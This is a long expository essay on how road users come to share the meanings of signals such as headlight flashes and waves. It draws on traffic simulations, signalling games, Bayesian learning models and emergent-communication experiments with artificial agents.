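People misjudge priority too. Strelau and Deml, in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, showed 140 people videos in which three cars reach a T-junction together. Under German rules, each car has to give way to one of the others, so nobody has priority. The researchers asked 33 of the participants who had the right of way, and most answered wrongly, often choosing the car coming from the right. They had probably applied one of the two relevant rules and overlooked the other. The study supports the idea that drivers disagree about priority, but the videos ended before the cars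 stopped, so it does not show how often drivers get stuck.

At the crossing without rules, signalling resolved every encounter. In one run, the cars started level and both drivers signalled a question after 3.4 seconds, but neither fully took in the other's. B's uncertainty grew again, and it repeated the question. A was slightly behind by then, so it signalled briefly at 5.2 seconds that it would yield, and continuously from 6 seconds. B then accelerated across. In some other runs, the leading car yielded to the one behind. The car that went first therefore wasn't always the one an observer would have chosen, but the signals led both drivers to expect the same order.

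A signal can also settle who goes first when drivers disagree about the rules. In a run with both rules and signals, each driver again thought that the other had priority. A asked, B signalled that it would yield, and A went. Signals help less when each driver thinks their own vehicle has priority, because neither plans to yield and there is no signal for claiming the crossing. In the run the paper describes, one driver eventually saw a collision coming and waited.

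### When the signal is false

Schumann and colleagues also tested a false yield signal. They programmed car B to signal that it was yielding while it kept driving at a constant speed, and let the simulated driver control car A. Car A started between 0 and 10 metres ahead of car B.

Most collisions happened when A's lead was between about 3.5 and 5.5 metres, or roughly half a second at that speed. With a larger lead, A got through the crossing before B arrived. With a much smaller lead, A's driver began to doubt the signal earlier and braked in time.

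In a run with a lead of 4 metres, A's driver believed the signal and chose to accelerate gently after 4.4 seconds. B would have had to brake harder and harder to do what it had signalled, and A's driver gradually stopped expecting it to. A's driver braked at 5.8 seconds, which was too late to avoid the collision but made it less severe.

The same thing could happen without deceit. If B's driver flashes to say "I'm coming" and holds their speed, but A's driver has learned that a flash means "come through", A's driver forms the same false belief as in the test. A real driver in B might notice A accelerating and brake, which the programmed car could not do.

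The test does not show how many of the collisions the signal caused, because the researchers describe no comparison runs in which B held its speed without signalling. The range of 3.5 to 5.5 metres comes from this one crossing and these speeds, and would presumably change if either did.

### What the simulation assumes

Schumann and colleagues build in a signal-to-intent mapping, so the simulated drivers never have to learn what a signal means, and refer to other work for how people might come to share one. In this mapping, a yield signal always stands for an intention to yield. The results therefore show how much a shared meaning can help once it exists.

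The model also assumes that a driver can see a signal equally well from any distance and never mistakes one for another. On a real street, a windscreen can hide a driver's hand until the cars are close, by which time both may have braked.

A less obvious limitation is that drivers ask because of what they believe about whether the other driver has agreed to yield, and only signals update that belief. The other car's movement affects where a driver expects it to be, but not this belief. A driver is therefore as likely to ask when one car is far ahead as when the two are level, even though it is already obvious in the first case which car will go first.

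This weakens the paper's explanation of why explicit signals are rare in real traffic. Schumann and colleagues argue that movement and rules resolve most conflicts, so drivers need signals only when both fail. That is plausible and fits what observers see at crossings. But their simulated drivers do not ask less often when movement has already resolved the conflict, so the simulation doesn't properly reproduce the pattern it is supposed to explain.

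The researchers also adjusted most of the new settings by hand. They strengthened the drivers' preference for keeping their speed because drivers sometimes stayed put when rules or signals had already made it safe to cross. This is a reasonable fix for an imperfect search for plans, but the deadlock rates partly reflect the hand-tuning, so the order of the four conditions is more informative than the percentages.

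An obvious improvement would be to base the belief about yielding on movement and rules as well as signals. A driver with a big lead would then rightly see no need to ask. However, Schumann and colleagues warn that such a driver could confirm its own guess. If it is fairly sure that the other car will yield, it predicts that the car will slow down, and if it then treats this prediction as evidence, it becomes surer still.

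Suppose the driver starts out 70% sure that the other driver means to yield, and that slowing is twice as likely from a driver who means to yield as from one who doesn't. Seeing the other car slow down would justify raising that belief to 82%. But a driver who counts a prediction of slowing as an observation also gets to 82%, and to 95% after two more rounds, without having seen anything. Bayes' rule avoids this error as long as the driver counts only actual observations and compares how likely they are under each intention. This is harder when the belief also affects how the driver estimates the other car's speed, and the paper says only that such a model would need careful balancing.

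The simulated drivers also don't reason about each other's beliefs. They have common ground when their separate predictions agree on who will go first. Schumann and colleagues suspect that nested reasoning about beliefs matters less on the road than many researchers have supposed. But *Active inference as a unified model of collision avoidance behavior* (2025), the preprint of the single-driver model, suggested that such deeper reasoning might be particularly relevant to interactions. Nested reasoning seems most useful when a sender doubts that the receiver knows the local custom, a situation the simulation leaves out.

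These assumptions may come to matter in practice because Waymo (2026) already uses the single-driver model as a benchmark for how well its automated vehicles avoid crashes, and expects that the model can be extended to interactions between road users. If the extended benchmark kept the built-in mapping, it would compare those vehicles with an imaginary driver who never misunderstands a signal.

### One mapping for the sender and another for the receiver

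An earlier model from Delft separates sending a message from understanding it. In *Modelling communication-enabled traffic interactions*, Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink (2023) give each driver a plan, a belief about where the other car will be, and a personal limit on risk. A driver keeps its plan while the risk it perceives stays below that limit. Once the risk reaches the limit, the driver looks for a new plan that is safe enough, whereas drivers in many older models look for the best possible plan.

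Communication connects one driver's plan to the other driver's belief. A model of this communication has to specify which signals the drivers use, how a plan leads to a signal, and how a signal changes a belief. The sender's mapping from plan to signal corresponds to the likelihood in Bayes' rule, and the receiver uses an estimate of that likelihood to update their belief. The two drivers share a meaning to the extent that the receiver's estimate matches what senders do.

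This arrangement lets researchers study misunderstandings in which neither driver lies. They could give one driver the habits of place B and the other the expectations of place A. Schumann and colleagues use only one mapping for both drivers, so they had to program a deceiver to produce a false belief.

Siebinga and colleagues haven't run this experiment, because their simulated drivers communicate only through movement. In the worked example in their preprint, *A model of communication-enabled traffic interactions* (2023), each driver sees the other's position and speed perfectly and predicts future positions from them. The example also has a revealing flaw in how beliefs change. After each observation, the variance of the belief, which measures how uncertain the driver is, becomes:

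new variance = old variance × σ² / (σ² + old variance / *t*²)

σ² is a fixed allowance for how much the other car's speed may change, and *t* is how far ahead the driver is predicting. The fraction is always less than one, and the observed speed does not appear in it. Every observation therefore makes the driver more certain, even if the other car keeps switching between braking and accelerating, which would make a sensible driver less certain.

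The 2024 version corrects this by making inconsistent movement increase the uncertainty. Unlike the simulated crossing, it was also compared with people. *A model of dyadic merging interactions explains human drivers' behavior* (Siebinga, Zgonnikov and Abbink, 2024) uses data from nine pairs of drivers in linked simulators, where two roads merged into one. The drivers could accelerate and brake but not steer, neither had priority, and they could communicate only through the movement of their cars. Across 990 trials, the human drivers collided 28 times and the simulated drivers 29 times. The simulation also came close to the human drivers in the gaps they left and in who went first.

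None of the people came to a complete standstill, whereas about half of the encounters between level cars ended in one in the simulated crossing with movement alone. People may therefore be better at breaking a tie than Schumann and colleagues' simulated drivers. If so, the simulation overstates how much signals help.

Differences between the two situations could also explain this. Participants had instructions to keep their initial speed, which discouraged stopping, and a simulated crash hurts nobody. Each participant also knowingly completed 110 merges against the same opponent, as *Merging in a Coupled Driving Simulator* (2023) points out. A pair could have settled into a habit of who goes first.

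The simulated drivers occasionally stopped while merging because of a misunderstanding. In two trials, the left driver began to accelerate and the right driver braked in response. By then the left driver was braking too, so both cars slowed down, each reacting to what the other had done a moment earlier. Some of the human pairs had the same misunderstanding, and some of those trials ended in a collision.

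## How do people come to share a meaning?

Real drivers, unlike the simulated drivers at the crossing, have to learn which intent each signal expresses, mostly without anyone explaining it, and drivers in the same town have to learn roughly the same meanings. Philosophers and mathematicians have used simple games to show how an arbitrary signal can acquire a meaning through trial and error. Psychologists have studied how people carry a meaning from one partner to the next, and theorists of active inference have tried to explain why people expect to be understood at all. None of this work is about traffic, so applying it to the road takes some inference.

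### A game with two good answers

David Lewis used a game to explain how a signal can have a meaning that nobody agreed on in words. A sender knows the situation and sends a signal. The receiver sees only the signal and chooses an act. Both win if the act suits the situation, and otherwise both lose.

The smallest interesting version has two situations, two signals and two acts. At the narrow gap, suppose the oncoming driver has already decided whether to wait or go, and can either flash or not flash. The other driver then goes or waits. Two codes work perfectly:

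| | Oncoming driver will wait | Oncoming driver will go |
|---|---|---|
| Code 1 | Flashes, and the other driver goes | Doesn't flash, and the other driver waits |
| Code 2 | Doesn't flash, and the other driver goes | Flashes, and the other driver waits |

These are pure versions of the customs in the invented places A and B. If the oncoming driver follows code 1 and the other driver follows code 2, they fail every time, because either both wait or both go.

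The philosopher Brian Skyrms asked how little the players need to know to arrive at one of these codes. One answer uses urns filled with balls:

1. The oncoming driver has one urn for "I'll wait" and another for "I'll go". Each starts with one "flash" ball and one "no flash" ball.
2. The other driver has one urn for seeing a flash and another for seeing none. Each starts with one "go" ball and one "wait" ball.
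3. Each driver draws a ball at random from the urn that fits the situation, does what it says and puts it back.
4. If the encounter goes well, each driver adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they used. If it goes badly, the urns stay as they are.

At the start, the drivers succeed half the time by luck. Suppose that in their first encounter, the oncoming driver means to wait and flashes, and the other driver goes. The next time the oncoming driver means to wait, the chance of a flash is two thirds, and the chance that the other driver responds to a flash by going is also two thirds. But the drivers have learned nothing yet about the other cases, so their overall chance of success rises only from 50% to 51%.

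These small gains add up. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* that if both situations are equally common, the share of successful encounters approaches 100% in the long run. The drivers are equally likely to settle on either code, which could explain how two towns with equally sensible drivers develop opposite customs. If the urns start with unequal numbers of balls, the drivers still settle on a code, but the two codes are no longer equally likely.

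The proof depends on a measure of how far the drivers have moved towards one code or the other. It uses the oncoming driver's balls, each counted as a share of the total in both urns:

Q = (wait, flash) × (go, no flash) − (wait, no flash) × (go, flash)

When Q is zero, flashes carry no information. Further encounters tend to push a positive Q up, towards code 1, and a negative Q down, towards code 2. A state in which flashes mean nothing is therefore unstable, and a few lucky successes are enough to move the drivers out of it.

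The drivers in this game don't reason about each other and don't even have to know that they are communicating. But they must find out after each encounter whether it went well, and the theorem doesn't establish how many encounters they need.

### When learning gets stuck

The result depends on the two situations being equally common. If nine out of ten oncoming drivers go first, a driver who always waits will be right 90% of the time without looking at anyone's headlights. In *Some dynamics of signaling games*, Huttegger, Skyrms and colleagues describe a model in which successful strategies spread through a large population. When one situation is more common, some populations end up always choosing the act that suits it, and the signal never acquires a meaning.

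More than two situations cause a different problem. As Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) proved in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, learners with urns still get better on average, but they can settle on a code that falls short of the best one. Suppose road users have four equally common messages and four signals, and arrive at this code:

| Message | Signal |
|---|---|
| "Thank you" | A wave or a nod |
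| "Watch out" | The horn |
| "I'll wait" | A flash |
| "I'll go" | A flash |

Two signals both mean thanks, while a flash can mean either of two opposite messages. The receiver has to guess which one is meant, so a quarter of all encounters fail. A sender who tried to fix this by nodding to mean "I'll go" would be misunderstood, because everyone takes a nod to mean thanks.

This made-up code is rather like the real one, in which drivers flash their headlights both to yield and to claim priority, and pedestrians have several movements for "stop". The resemblance shows that a poor code can last even when everybody would gain from a better one, though it doesn't prove that road signals developed this way.

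Mistakes can help a population arrive at a working code. *Minimal Requirements for the Emergence of Learned Signaling* describes simulations in which children learn signals from their parents with some errors. Many populations got stuck with signals that had more than one meaning, but this happened less often when learners made more errors. Huttegger and colleagues report a similar result when one situation is more common than others. Nearly all populations arrive at a working code if senders and receivers occasionally switch strategy at random, at the same rate.

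### When both drivers want to go first

In Lewis's game the players have the same interests. Drivers all want to avoid a collision, but each may also want to go first. *Negotiating the Traffic* (Chater, Misyak and colleagues, 2018) describes driving as negotiating with other people over shared road space, and in a negotiation people don't always gain by being honest.

Huttegger and colleagues analyse a game that shows the difficulty. Here it is with their payoffs and an invented road setting, in which an oncoming driver either can't stop in time or could stop easily. The first number is the payoff to the oncoming driver and the second is the payoff to the other driver:

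| | The other driver waits | The other driver goes |
|---|---|---|
| Oncoming driver can't stop | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Oncoming driver could stop | 1, 0 | 0.8, 1 |

Suppose a flash means "I can't stop" and everybody is honest. A driver who could stop gets a payoff of 0.8 by not flashing, but would get 1 by flashing. If every such driver flashes, the signal no longer shows who can stop, and other drivers have no reason to heed it. The game has no equilibrium, or pattern that both sides would want to keep to, in which the signal is informative.

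On a real road, a collision is much worse than a short wait, so a driver who can't trust the flash will probably wait. The bluffing driver then gets to go first, and the flash still carries no information.

An offer to give way is easier to trust than a claim to priority. A driver who flashes their headlights to let someone through and then drives on usually gains nothing and risks a crash. Offers to give way should therefore be easier to keep honest, at least between drivers who want to avoid a crash.

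When interests are only partly shared, a sender can also benefit from being vague. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* gives an example in which the sender and receiver prefer different acts in two of three situations. The sender uses the same signal for both, and the receiver responds with a compromise that earns the sender 10 points and the receiver 8. If the sender used a different signal for each, the receiver would choose an act that earns the sender 2 points and the receiver 10. Similarly, a driver who would stop if pressed may prefer not to let the other driver know.

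Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, tested how much common interest communication requires. They generated games with random payoffs and measured how similarly the sender and receiver ranked the possible acts in each situation, examining 1,500 games at each level of similarity. The more the rankings agreed, the more games had an equilibrium in which the sender gave useful information and the receiver acted on it. A few games had such an equilibrium even when the rankings were exactly opposite.

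Small groups may also do better than the equilibrium suggests. Huttegger and colleagues simulated a small population playing the game in the table, with 40% of senders unable to stop. The population spent 57% of its time signalling honestly. Senders get an average payoff of 0.48 when nobody communicates, 0.88 when everyone is honest and 1 when they successfully bluff. They gain more by moving to honesty than by then moving to bluffing, so honesty spreads more easily than it breaks down. This advantage shrinks as the population grows, which suggests that honest claims to priority would last longer in a village than in a city.

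### From one partner to everybody

A driver modelled with urns treats everyone alike, but real drivers can learn that one neighbour flashes their headlights to yield and another to go first. If they learned about each person separately, though, they would have to start again with every stranger.

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, propose that people hold beliefs at two levels. One level concerns what a particular partner means by a signal, and the other concerns what people in the community generally mean by it. Bayes' rule connects them:

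P(partner's meanings, community's meanings | partner's behaviour) ∝ P(partner's behaviour | partner's meanings) × P(partner's meanings | community's meanings) × P(community's meanings)

When people meet a stranger, they use their beliefs about the community to make a first guess at what the stranger means by a signal. What the stranger does then changes their beliefs about that person and, to a smaller extent, about everyone else. If several people use a signal in the same way, the learner becomes confident that the next stranger will too.

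The number of different people therefore matters more than the number of encounters. Suppose each driver always uses the flash in the same way, and a newcomer starts with no idea how many local drivers use it to yield. If one neighbour flashes to yield ten times, the newcomer knows what that neighbour means, but should put only a 67% chance on the next stranger meaning the same. If ten different drivers each flash to yield once, the newcomer should raise that chance to 92%.

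Hawkins and colleagues compared their theory with two simpler ones in simulations. Groups of four agents had to agree on names for two objects, and each agent worked with the other three in turn. Agents that lumped all partners together carried over habits that a new partner didn't share, so agreement within pairs fell from 99% to 85% at the first change of partners. Agents that learned about each partner separately didn't have this problem, but the group never developed a common vocabulary. Agents with both levels of belief, as their theory proposes, kept understanding their current partner while the whole group moved towards the same names.

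The researchers then ran an experiment with 92 people in 23 groups of four. In each pair, one person described an abstract shape in a chat box, and the other had to pick it out from four shapes. Both then saw whether the choice was correct. Each pair did this 16 times, swapping roles along the way, and then people changed partners until they had worked with everyone in their group.

Descriptions became shorter as a pair got used to each other, and longer again when people changed partners. But people's first description for each new partner was shorter than their first description for the previous one. They had evidently begun to expect a new partner from the group to understand labels they had used with someone else. Wording also became more alike across each group, and agreement within pairs didn't drop when people changed partners. Only the two-level theory predicted all of these results.

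Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that practice alone could have made the descriptions shorter. Their best evidence against this is that different groups settled on different descriptions, which suggests that people were learning their group's vocabulary as well as getting better at the task.

A second experiment shows that people develop the distinctions they need. In it, 127 pairs of people used invented words to pick out objects. Some pairs always had to tell very similar objects apart, and others never did. The pairs started with no shared meanings and got 19% of their first attempts right, but most learned to understand each other. Those who needed fine distinctions developed words for single objects, while broader words were enough for the rest. Drivers may not have developed a way to show which car a flash is for because they seldom need one. When they do, as in the example of Emily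 and the driver in the side road, the flash is too vague to show whom it is meant for.

### Why newcomers do most of the adapting

Hawkins and colleagues explain how people revise a first guess about a stranger. In *A World Unto Itself*, Vasil, Badcock and colleagues (2020) suggest that people make such a guess because humans have evolved to expect other people's minds to be like their own. In their active inference account, people communicate to gather evidence for this expectation. For example, someone who points at a bird and sees a friend look at it learns that they are both thinking about the bird.

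Vasil and colleagues support this with research on infants. Babies begin to point things out to others at around 9 to 12 months, in every culture studied. In one experiment, 12-month-olds were dissatisfied when an adult didn't respond properly to their pointing, and they pointed less as the experiment went on. Vasil and colleagues interpret this as infants giving up on a partner who provides no evidence of a shared understanding.

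On this account, successful communication also makes later communication easier for others. Vasil and colleagues compare it to people who walk the same way across a park every day. They wear a path into the grass that becomes clearer with use, and the next walker can follow it without having to work out where to go. Drivers on a country lane also wear a visible passing place into the verge when they keep pulling onto the same spot to let others pass. Similarly, each driver who flashes their headlights in the usual way makes the custom a little more reliable for everybody else. A driver who knows the custom can respond out of habit without inferring the sender's intention each time.

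The theory also explains why novices adapt to experienced people more than the reverse. When two people communicate, both adjust their beliefs, but the person with less precise beliefs adjusts more. Vasil and colleagues illustrate this with a simulation of two birds that learn to sing together. The birds' expectations about the song converged, and the bird with more precise expectations in effect taught the other.

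The same thing happens with simple counts. Suppose a novice's belief about flashes is equivalent to having seen 2 flashes, 1 from a driver who yielded, and a local driver's is equivalent to having seen 100, 80 from drivers who yielded. If each then sees a driver flash without yielding, the novice's estimate of how often flashing drivers yield falls from 50% to 33%, and the local driver's falls from 80% to 79%. The novice is also surrounded by people who follow the custom, while most local drivers rarely meet someone who doesn't.

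Expecting others to be like oneself is useful at home, where they mostly are, but it can mislead a driver abroad. Vasil and colleagues admit there is little direct evidence for their theory. The findings on infants fit the theory, but they also fit the simpler idea that babies stop doing things that don't work.

### How fast can a newcomer learn?

Consider a driver who moves from a place where 8 in 10 flashing drivers yield to one where only 1 in 10 does. If the driver's past experience is worth ten flashes, the estimated chance that a flashing driver will yield is:

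(8 + local yields) / (10 + local flashes)

After 10 local flashes with 1 yield, the newcomer's estimate is 9 out of 20, or 45%. After 30 flashes with 3 yields, it is 11 out of 40, or 27.5%, which is still well above the true figure of 10%. The newcomer would need about 130 flashes for the estimate to fall to 15%.

The speed depends heavily on how much the driver's past experience counts:

| Local flashes seen | Local yields | New driver (1 in 2) | Newcomer (8 in 10) | Newcomer with long experience (80 in 100) |
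|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| 10 | 1 | 17% | 45% | 74% |
| 30 | 3 | 12.5% | 27.5% | 64% |

A new driver with hardly any expectations learns the local custom much faster than one with years of experience elsewhere. After 30 flashes, the most experienced driver in the table still thinks a flash probably means "come through".

People may do better than this by realising that they are in a different kind of place. Hawkins and colleagues note that their theory could include separate communities, each with its own customs. Suppose the newcomer knows that 80% of flashing drivers yield in some places and only 10% do in others, and starts out 90% sure that this is a place of the first kind. If the first three flashing drivers all fail to yield, the newcomer's estimate of the chance that the next one will yield falls to 16%. The newcomer in the middle column of the figures above,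 who adds new cases to old ones, would still put it at 62%. Three flashes are enough because the newcomer already knows about the other custom and only has to recognise it, not discover it.

Real experience is messier than these counts, because the newcomer can't see what other drivers intended. Flashes can also be very rare. At the rate Lee and colleagues recorded, a pedestrian would see about 30 flashes in 10,000 encounters. Drivers who often meet at narrow gaps probably see more, but an adult who moves abroad could easily go months without seeing enough flashes to learn what they mean.

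### Learning from strangers

Most encounters in traffic last a few seconds and involve people who will never knowingly meet again. A driver has little chance to learn what a particular stranger means, so beliefs about what road users in general mean should matter most. Hawkins and colleagues say that treating all partners alike may be appropriate for anonymous drivers on a highway, even though it fails to explain conversation.

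Neighbours on the street with the parked vans, however, may recognise each other's cars and learn each other's habits. Drivers can also form expectations about groups, such as taxi drivers or people with foreign number plates. These expectations lie between the two levels in the theory and could be useful even in a single encounter.

Road users also can't avoid people who use a different code. In *Spontaneous emergence of groups and signaling diversity in dynamic networks* (2022), simulated agents could choose their partners, and some groups never agreed on one code because agents kept going back to partners whose habits happened to fit theirs. Drivers don't have that choice, so they should be under more pressure to share a code. This may be why customs seem to follow the borders of countries or regions, since people within them drive among each other all the time.

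Poor feedback is probably the main obstacle to learning on the road. Learning in the urn model depends on each attempt clearly succeeding or failing, and participants in the experiments saw the right answer after every attempt. In traffic, a driver who misreads a wave of thanks as an invitation may never find out. Theories that assume good feedback will therefore tend to overestimate how quickly people learn road signals and how well they end up agreeing on what the signals mean.

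The best way to check would be to watch people learn these meanings, but there is hardly any direct evidence of them doing so. The research on infants covers pointing, not how children learn what a driver's wave or flash means. There is some evidence that experienced and inexperienced drivers understand road signals differently. But comparing the two groups doesn't show how either one learned, and they may differ in other ways, such as age.

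People who move abroad would be the most informative group to study. The University of Melbourne's *A wave, a honk, or a headlight flash?* gives examples of signals they may have to relearn. Quick flashes can be an apology or thanks in Japan and a warning in Italy, while a string of flashes can express gratitude in Russia or Hungary. The article also mentions a survey in which about 90% of people knew they should wave in thanks, but only about 60% said they always did. A newcomer who learned the rule from a book would expect more waves than they would see. These findings don't show how long newcomers take to adjust, or whether they ever fully do.

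Researchers could test how drivers adapt to a new place by showing new arrivals the same video clips of flashes and gestures in their first week and again some months later. If drivers simply add new experience to old, those who drove longest at home should be the slowest to change how they interpret the signals. If they recognise that local customs differ, many should change their interpretations after only a few surprises, however long they have been driving.

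## What does a model of the world add to learning a signal's meaning?

Drivers rarely find out whether they understood a signal correctly, but they see what the traffic does next. A learner with a world model can use those observations instead of corrections. It predicts what other road users will do, compares the prediction with what happens, and looks for signals that would have improved the prediction.

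### Two learners watch the same waves

Suppose two newcomers at a crossing are trying to work out which gestures make cars stop. One counts how often cars stop after each gesture. The other also predicts what each car would have done without the gesture, and credits the gesture only with the difference between that prediction and what the car did.

In this invented example, 95% of braking cars stop, compared with 10% of cars keeping a steady speed. Pedestrians wave mostly at braking cars, to say thanks, and their waves have no effect on the drivers. They hold out an arm only at cars keeping a steady speed, and this persuades some drivers to stop.

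| | Wave | Arm held out | No gesture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars already braking | 40 | 0 | 60 |
| Cars holding their speed | 10 | 20 | 90 |
| Cars that stopped | 39 | 8 | 66 |
| Share that stopped | 78% | 40% | 44% |
| Stops expected without the gesture | 39 | 2 | 66 |
| Extra stops | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The counter records that 78% of cars stop after a wave and 44% after no gesture, so it wrongly learns that waving stops cars. It also misses the meaning of a held-out arm, which appears to have no effect or even to make drivers less likely to stop. The second learner predicts that 39 of the 50 cars that were waved at would have stopped anyway, so it attributes none of those stops to the wave. It attributes six of the eight stops after a held-out arm to that gesture.

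This mistake becomes dangerous when the counter starts to use the gesture. For a bystander, 78% is a fair forecast as long as pedestrians keep waving at the same kinds of car. But if a pedestrian relies on it and waves at a car that is holding its speed, there is only a 10% chance that the car will stop.

Real counts, such as the yielding rates from Qatar, can mislead in the same way. In the example, stopping looks 1.8 times as likely with a wave, even though the wave has no effect.

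The second learner can also better guess what the sender wanted. For example, a gesture that comes after the braking and changes nothing is more likely to be thanks than a request.

However, this learner depends on accurate predictions. *Apollo World* (2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Baidu, points out that a recorded drive captures only one outcome. Nobody can observe what the same car would have done without the wave. A learner whose model ignored braking would expect 22 stops after the 50 waves and attribute the other 17 to the wave, making the same mistake as the counter. The same error occurs on a smaller scale whenever pedestrians notice something about a car that the model leaves out.

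### When counting is enough

The counter could have avoided the mistake without a world model by keeping separate counts for braking cars and cars holding their speed. Among the braking cars, 95% stopped whether they got a wave (38 of 40) or no gesture (57 of 60). The same signal can indicate different intents in different situations, and keeping separate counts is the simplest way to account for that.

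But five bands of speed, five of distance, three degrees of braking and four road layouts give 300 different situations, and the 220 encounters in the example would leave most of them with one case or none. A world model can fill these gaps, because what it learns about a car braking at 40 km/h also helps it predict what a car braking at 45 will do.

A learner can still learn a lot from association alone. *From joint attention to shared symbols* (Taniguchi, Hashimoto and Ishikawa, 2026) cites experiments in which infants learned which word went with which object from regularities across many occasions, each ambiguous by itself. Road users have only a small set of signals to learn, so association may well be enough for the common ones on familiar streets. A world model should help most with a rare gesture in an unfamiliar situation, where the learner has few past cases to draw on.

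### Keeping the signs that help both sides predict

The newcomers at the crossing only watch, but two road users who signal to each other must also arrive at the same meaning without being able to inspect each other's world models. Collective predictive coding is a theory of how they could do this. It builds on predictive coding, the idea that an agent predicts what it will sense and revises its internal model when the prediction is wrong. In the collective version, each agent predicts its own observations, and the agents keep a shared sign when it improves all their predictions.

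*Atom as an Agent* (2026) illustrates this with several people looking at one apple from different sides. They settle on the word "apple", and each uses it to predict what they will see from their own side.

The idea from this research, which isn't about traffic, also applies to the narrow gap, where a flash could stand for the order in which two cars will go. A driver who flashes to yield expects to see the other car come through. If the other driver connects the flash with the same order, they expect to see the flashing car stay where it is, and both predictions come true. Otherwise, at least one driver's prediction will be wrong.

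Taniguchi, Ueda and colleagues (2025) go further in *Generative Emergent Communication*, suggesting that human language holds a collective world model built from many people's experience, and that large language models learn an approximation of it from text. If so, a language model could learn from text alone that a flash has different meanings in different countries.

Taniguchi, Yoshida and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent Communication through Metropolis-Hastings Naming Game with Deep Generative Models*, turned the theory into a game for two programs:

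1. Both players look at the same object from different angles, and each forms its own internal representation of it.
2. The speaker draws a name at random, with better odds for names that fit its own representation.
3. The listener compares how well this name and its current name fit what it perceives. It then adopts the new name or keeps the old one.
4. After going through all the objects, the listener revises what it takes each name to stand for.
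5. The players swap roles and start again.

The rule in step 3 is:

chance of accepting = min(1, P(listener's perception | speaker's name) / P(listener's perception | listener's current name))

If the listener's perception has a probability of 0.2 under the speaker's name and 0.4 under the listener's current name, the listener accepts the speaker's name half the time. If the two probabilities are swapped, the listener always accepts it.

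In the naming game, nobody tells the players whether a name was right, whereas in Lewis's game both players learn from success and failure. The naming game therefore works without this feedback, which is scarce in traffic, but it requires joint attention, meaning that the players know they are looking at the same object.

The researchers proved that this game is a case of the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard method for sampling from a complicated probability distribution. The names the players use are in effect samples from the beliefs that a single reasoner would hold after seeing what both players saw.

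They then tested the game on 10,000 images of handwritten digits and 2,350 images of ten kinds of fruit and vegetable. One player saw each image upright and the other saw it rotated. In the table, a score of 1 is perfect and a score near 0 is no better than chance. The sorting scores are for the first and second player.

| | Sorting digits | Sharing names for digits | Sorting fruit | Sharing names for fruit |
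|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming game | 0.78, 0.78 | 0.91 | 0.76, 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Listener accepts every name | 0.68, 0.65 | 0.81 | 0.52, 0.50 | 0.58 |
| No communication | 0.65, 0.68 | 0.04 | 0.64, 0.65 | −0.08 |
| One program with access to both players | 0.81 | – | 0.74 | – |

The players of the naming game learned to share names and got better at sorting the images, nearly matching or slightly beating the program with access to both. With the fruit, players who accepted every name sorted worse than players who never communicated, because they also adopted their partner's mistakes. A newcomer who copies every driver's use of the flash could go wrong in the same way if some of those drivers are newcomers too.

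A town has more than two drivers, and *Recursive Metropolis-Hastings naming game* extends the game to larger groups.

### Two agents draw a star

*Decentralized Collective World Model for Emergent Communication and Coordination* (Nomura, Aoki and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory from naming digits and fruit, which don't move, to a changing scene in which the agents also have to act. Two simulated agents jointly move a point around a star-shaped curve. One sees the point's horizontal position fully but its vertical position only roughly, and the other sees the reverse. In the hardest version, each agent sees only one of the two coordinates. Both agents' actions affect both coordinates, so an agent can't control only the coordinate it sees.

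Each agent has its own world model, which predicts the next state of the scene from the previous state, its own action and the latest message. It learns by reducing a loss, which is a measure of its errors:

loss = observation error + 0.01 × state error + 0.005 × message mismatch

- **Observation error** is how badly the agent's internal state reproduces what it observes.
- **State error** is the gap between the state that the agent predicted and the state it infers once it has the new observation.
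- **Message mismatch** is low when the agent's message is closer to its partner's message from the same moment than to its partner's messages from other moments.

The third term is a substitute, because in the original theory a single message depends on the internal states of both agents, and separate agents can't observe each other's states. They can only compare the messages they exchange.

The printed formula for this term seems to contain an error. It divides one negative similarity score by another, so as written it would reward the agents for sending different messages. The researchers presumably made the scores positive first, as is usual with this kind of loss, since their agents did learn to send nearly identical messages.

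When the agents act, each works out its messages for the last ten steps and sends them to its partner. It then checks whether its own messages or its partner's better explain what it has recently observed, and uses the better set to choose its next move. A partner's messages therefore affect an agent's move only if they help explain what that agent has observed.

Nomura and colleagues compared these agents with two alternatives. In one, the agents didn't communicate. In the other, which they call "BrainConnected", a central component produced one message from both agents' internal states. All the agents learned to move by imitating expert demonstrations.

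When both agents could see everything, the three versions drew about equally well. When their views were restricted, the centrally connected agents drew best, the communicating agents came second, and the agents without communication came last. The communicating agents' lead over those without communication grew as the views got rougher.

The researchers also switched off messages in agents that had learned with them. This made little difference except when each agent saw only one coordinate; those agents consistently drew better with messages. Similarly, road users at crossings seem to manage without explicit signals as long as they can see what they need.

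The separate agents' messages reflected the point's true position better than the centrally connected agents' messages did, although the connected agents drew better. Nomura and colleagues conclude that agents develop more meaningful signs when they can't see each other's internal states. But the connected version also lacked the message-mismatch term, so the experiment can't show which difference was responsible.

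A bigger gap is that the experiment had no version without a world model. It shows that two agents with separate world models can develop a shared sign and use it to act together, but not that they do this better than agents that only associate messages with outcomes.

The task is also very different from road traffic. The agents wanted the same result, exchanged messages at every step, and never had to work out whether a movement was a message. They also learned only from successful demonstrations, so they had no experience of failing to coordinate. Nomura and colleagues suspect that this is partly why these agents drew less well than the connected agents.

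### What two observers have in common

Collective predictive coding started out by assuming that agents have a shared sign to learn. In their 2026 paper, Taniguchi and colleagues derive this sign from joint attention. They consider two observers who see an object from different sides and form private impressions of it. If both are looking at the same object, their impressions will tend to go together. The strength of the connection is:

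connection = ln [P(both impressions | same object) / (P(first impression) × P(second impression))]

For example, suppose a pedestrian and a cyclist are watching an approaching car that has an even chance of yielding. Each has an 80% chance of thinking the car is slowing if it is going to yield, and a 20% chance if it isn't. If they are watching the same car, both will think it is slowing 34% of the time. If they are watching two unrelated cars, the figure is 25%. The connection is ln(0.34/0.25), or 0.31. If only one of them thinks the car is slowing, the connection is −0.45, because this is less likely with one car than with two.

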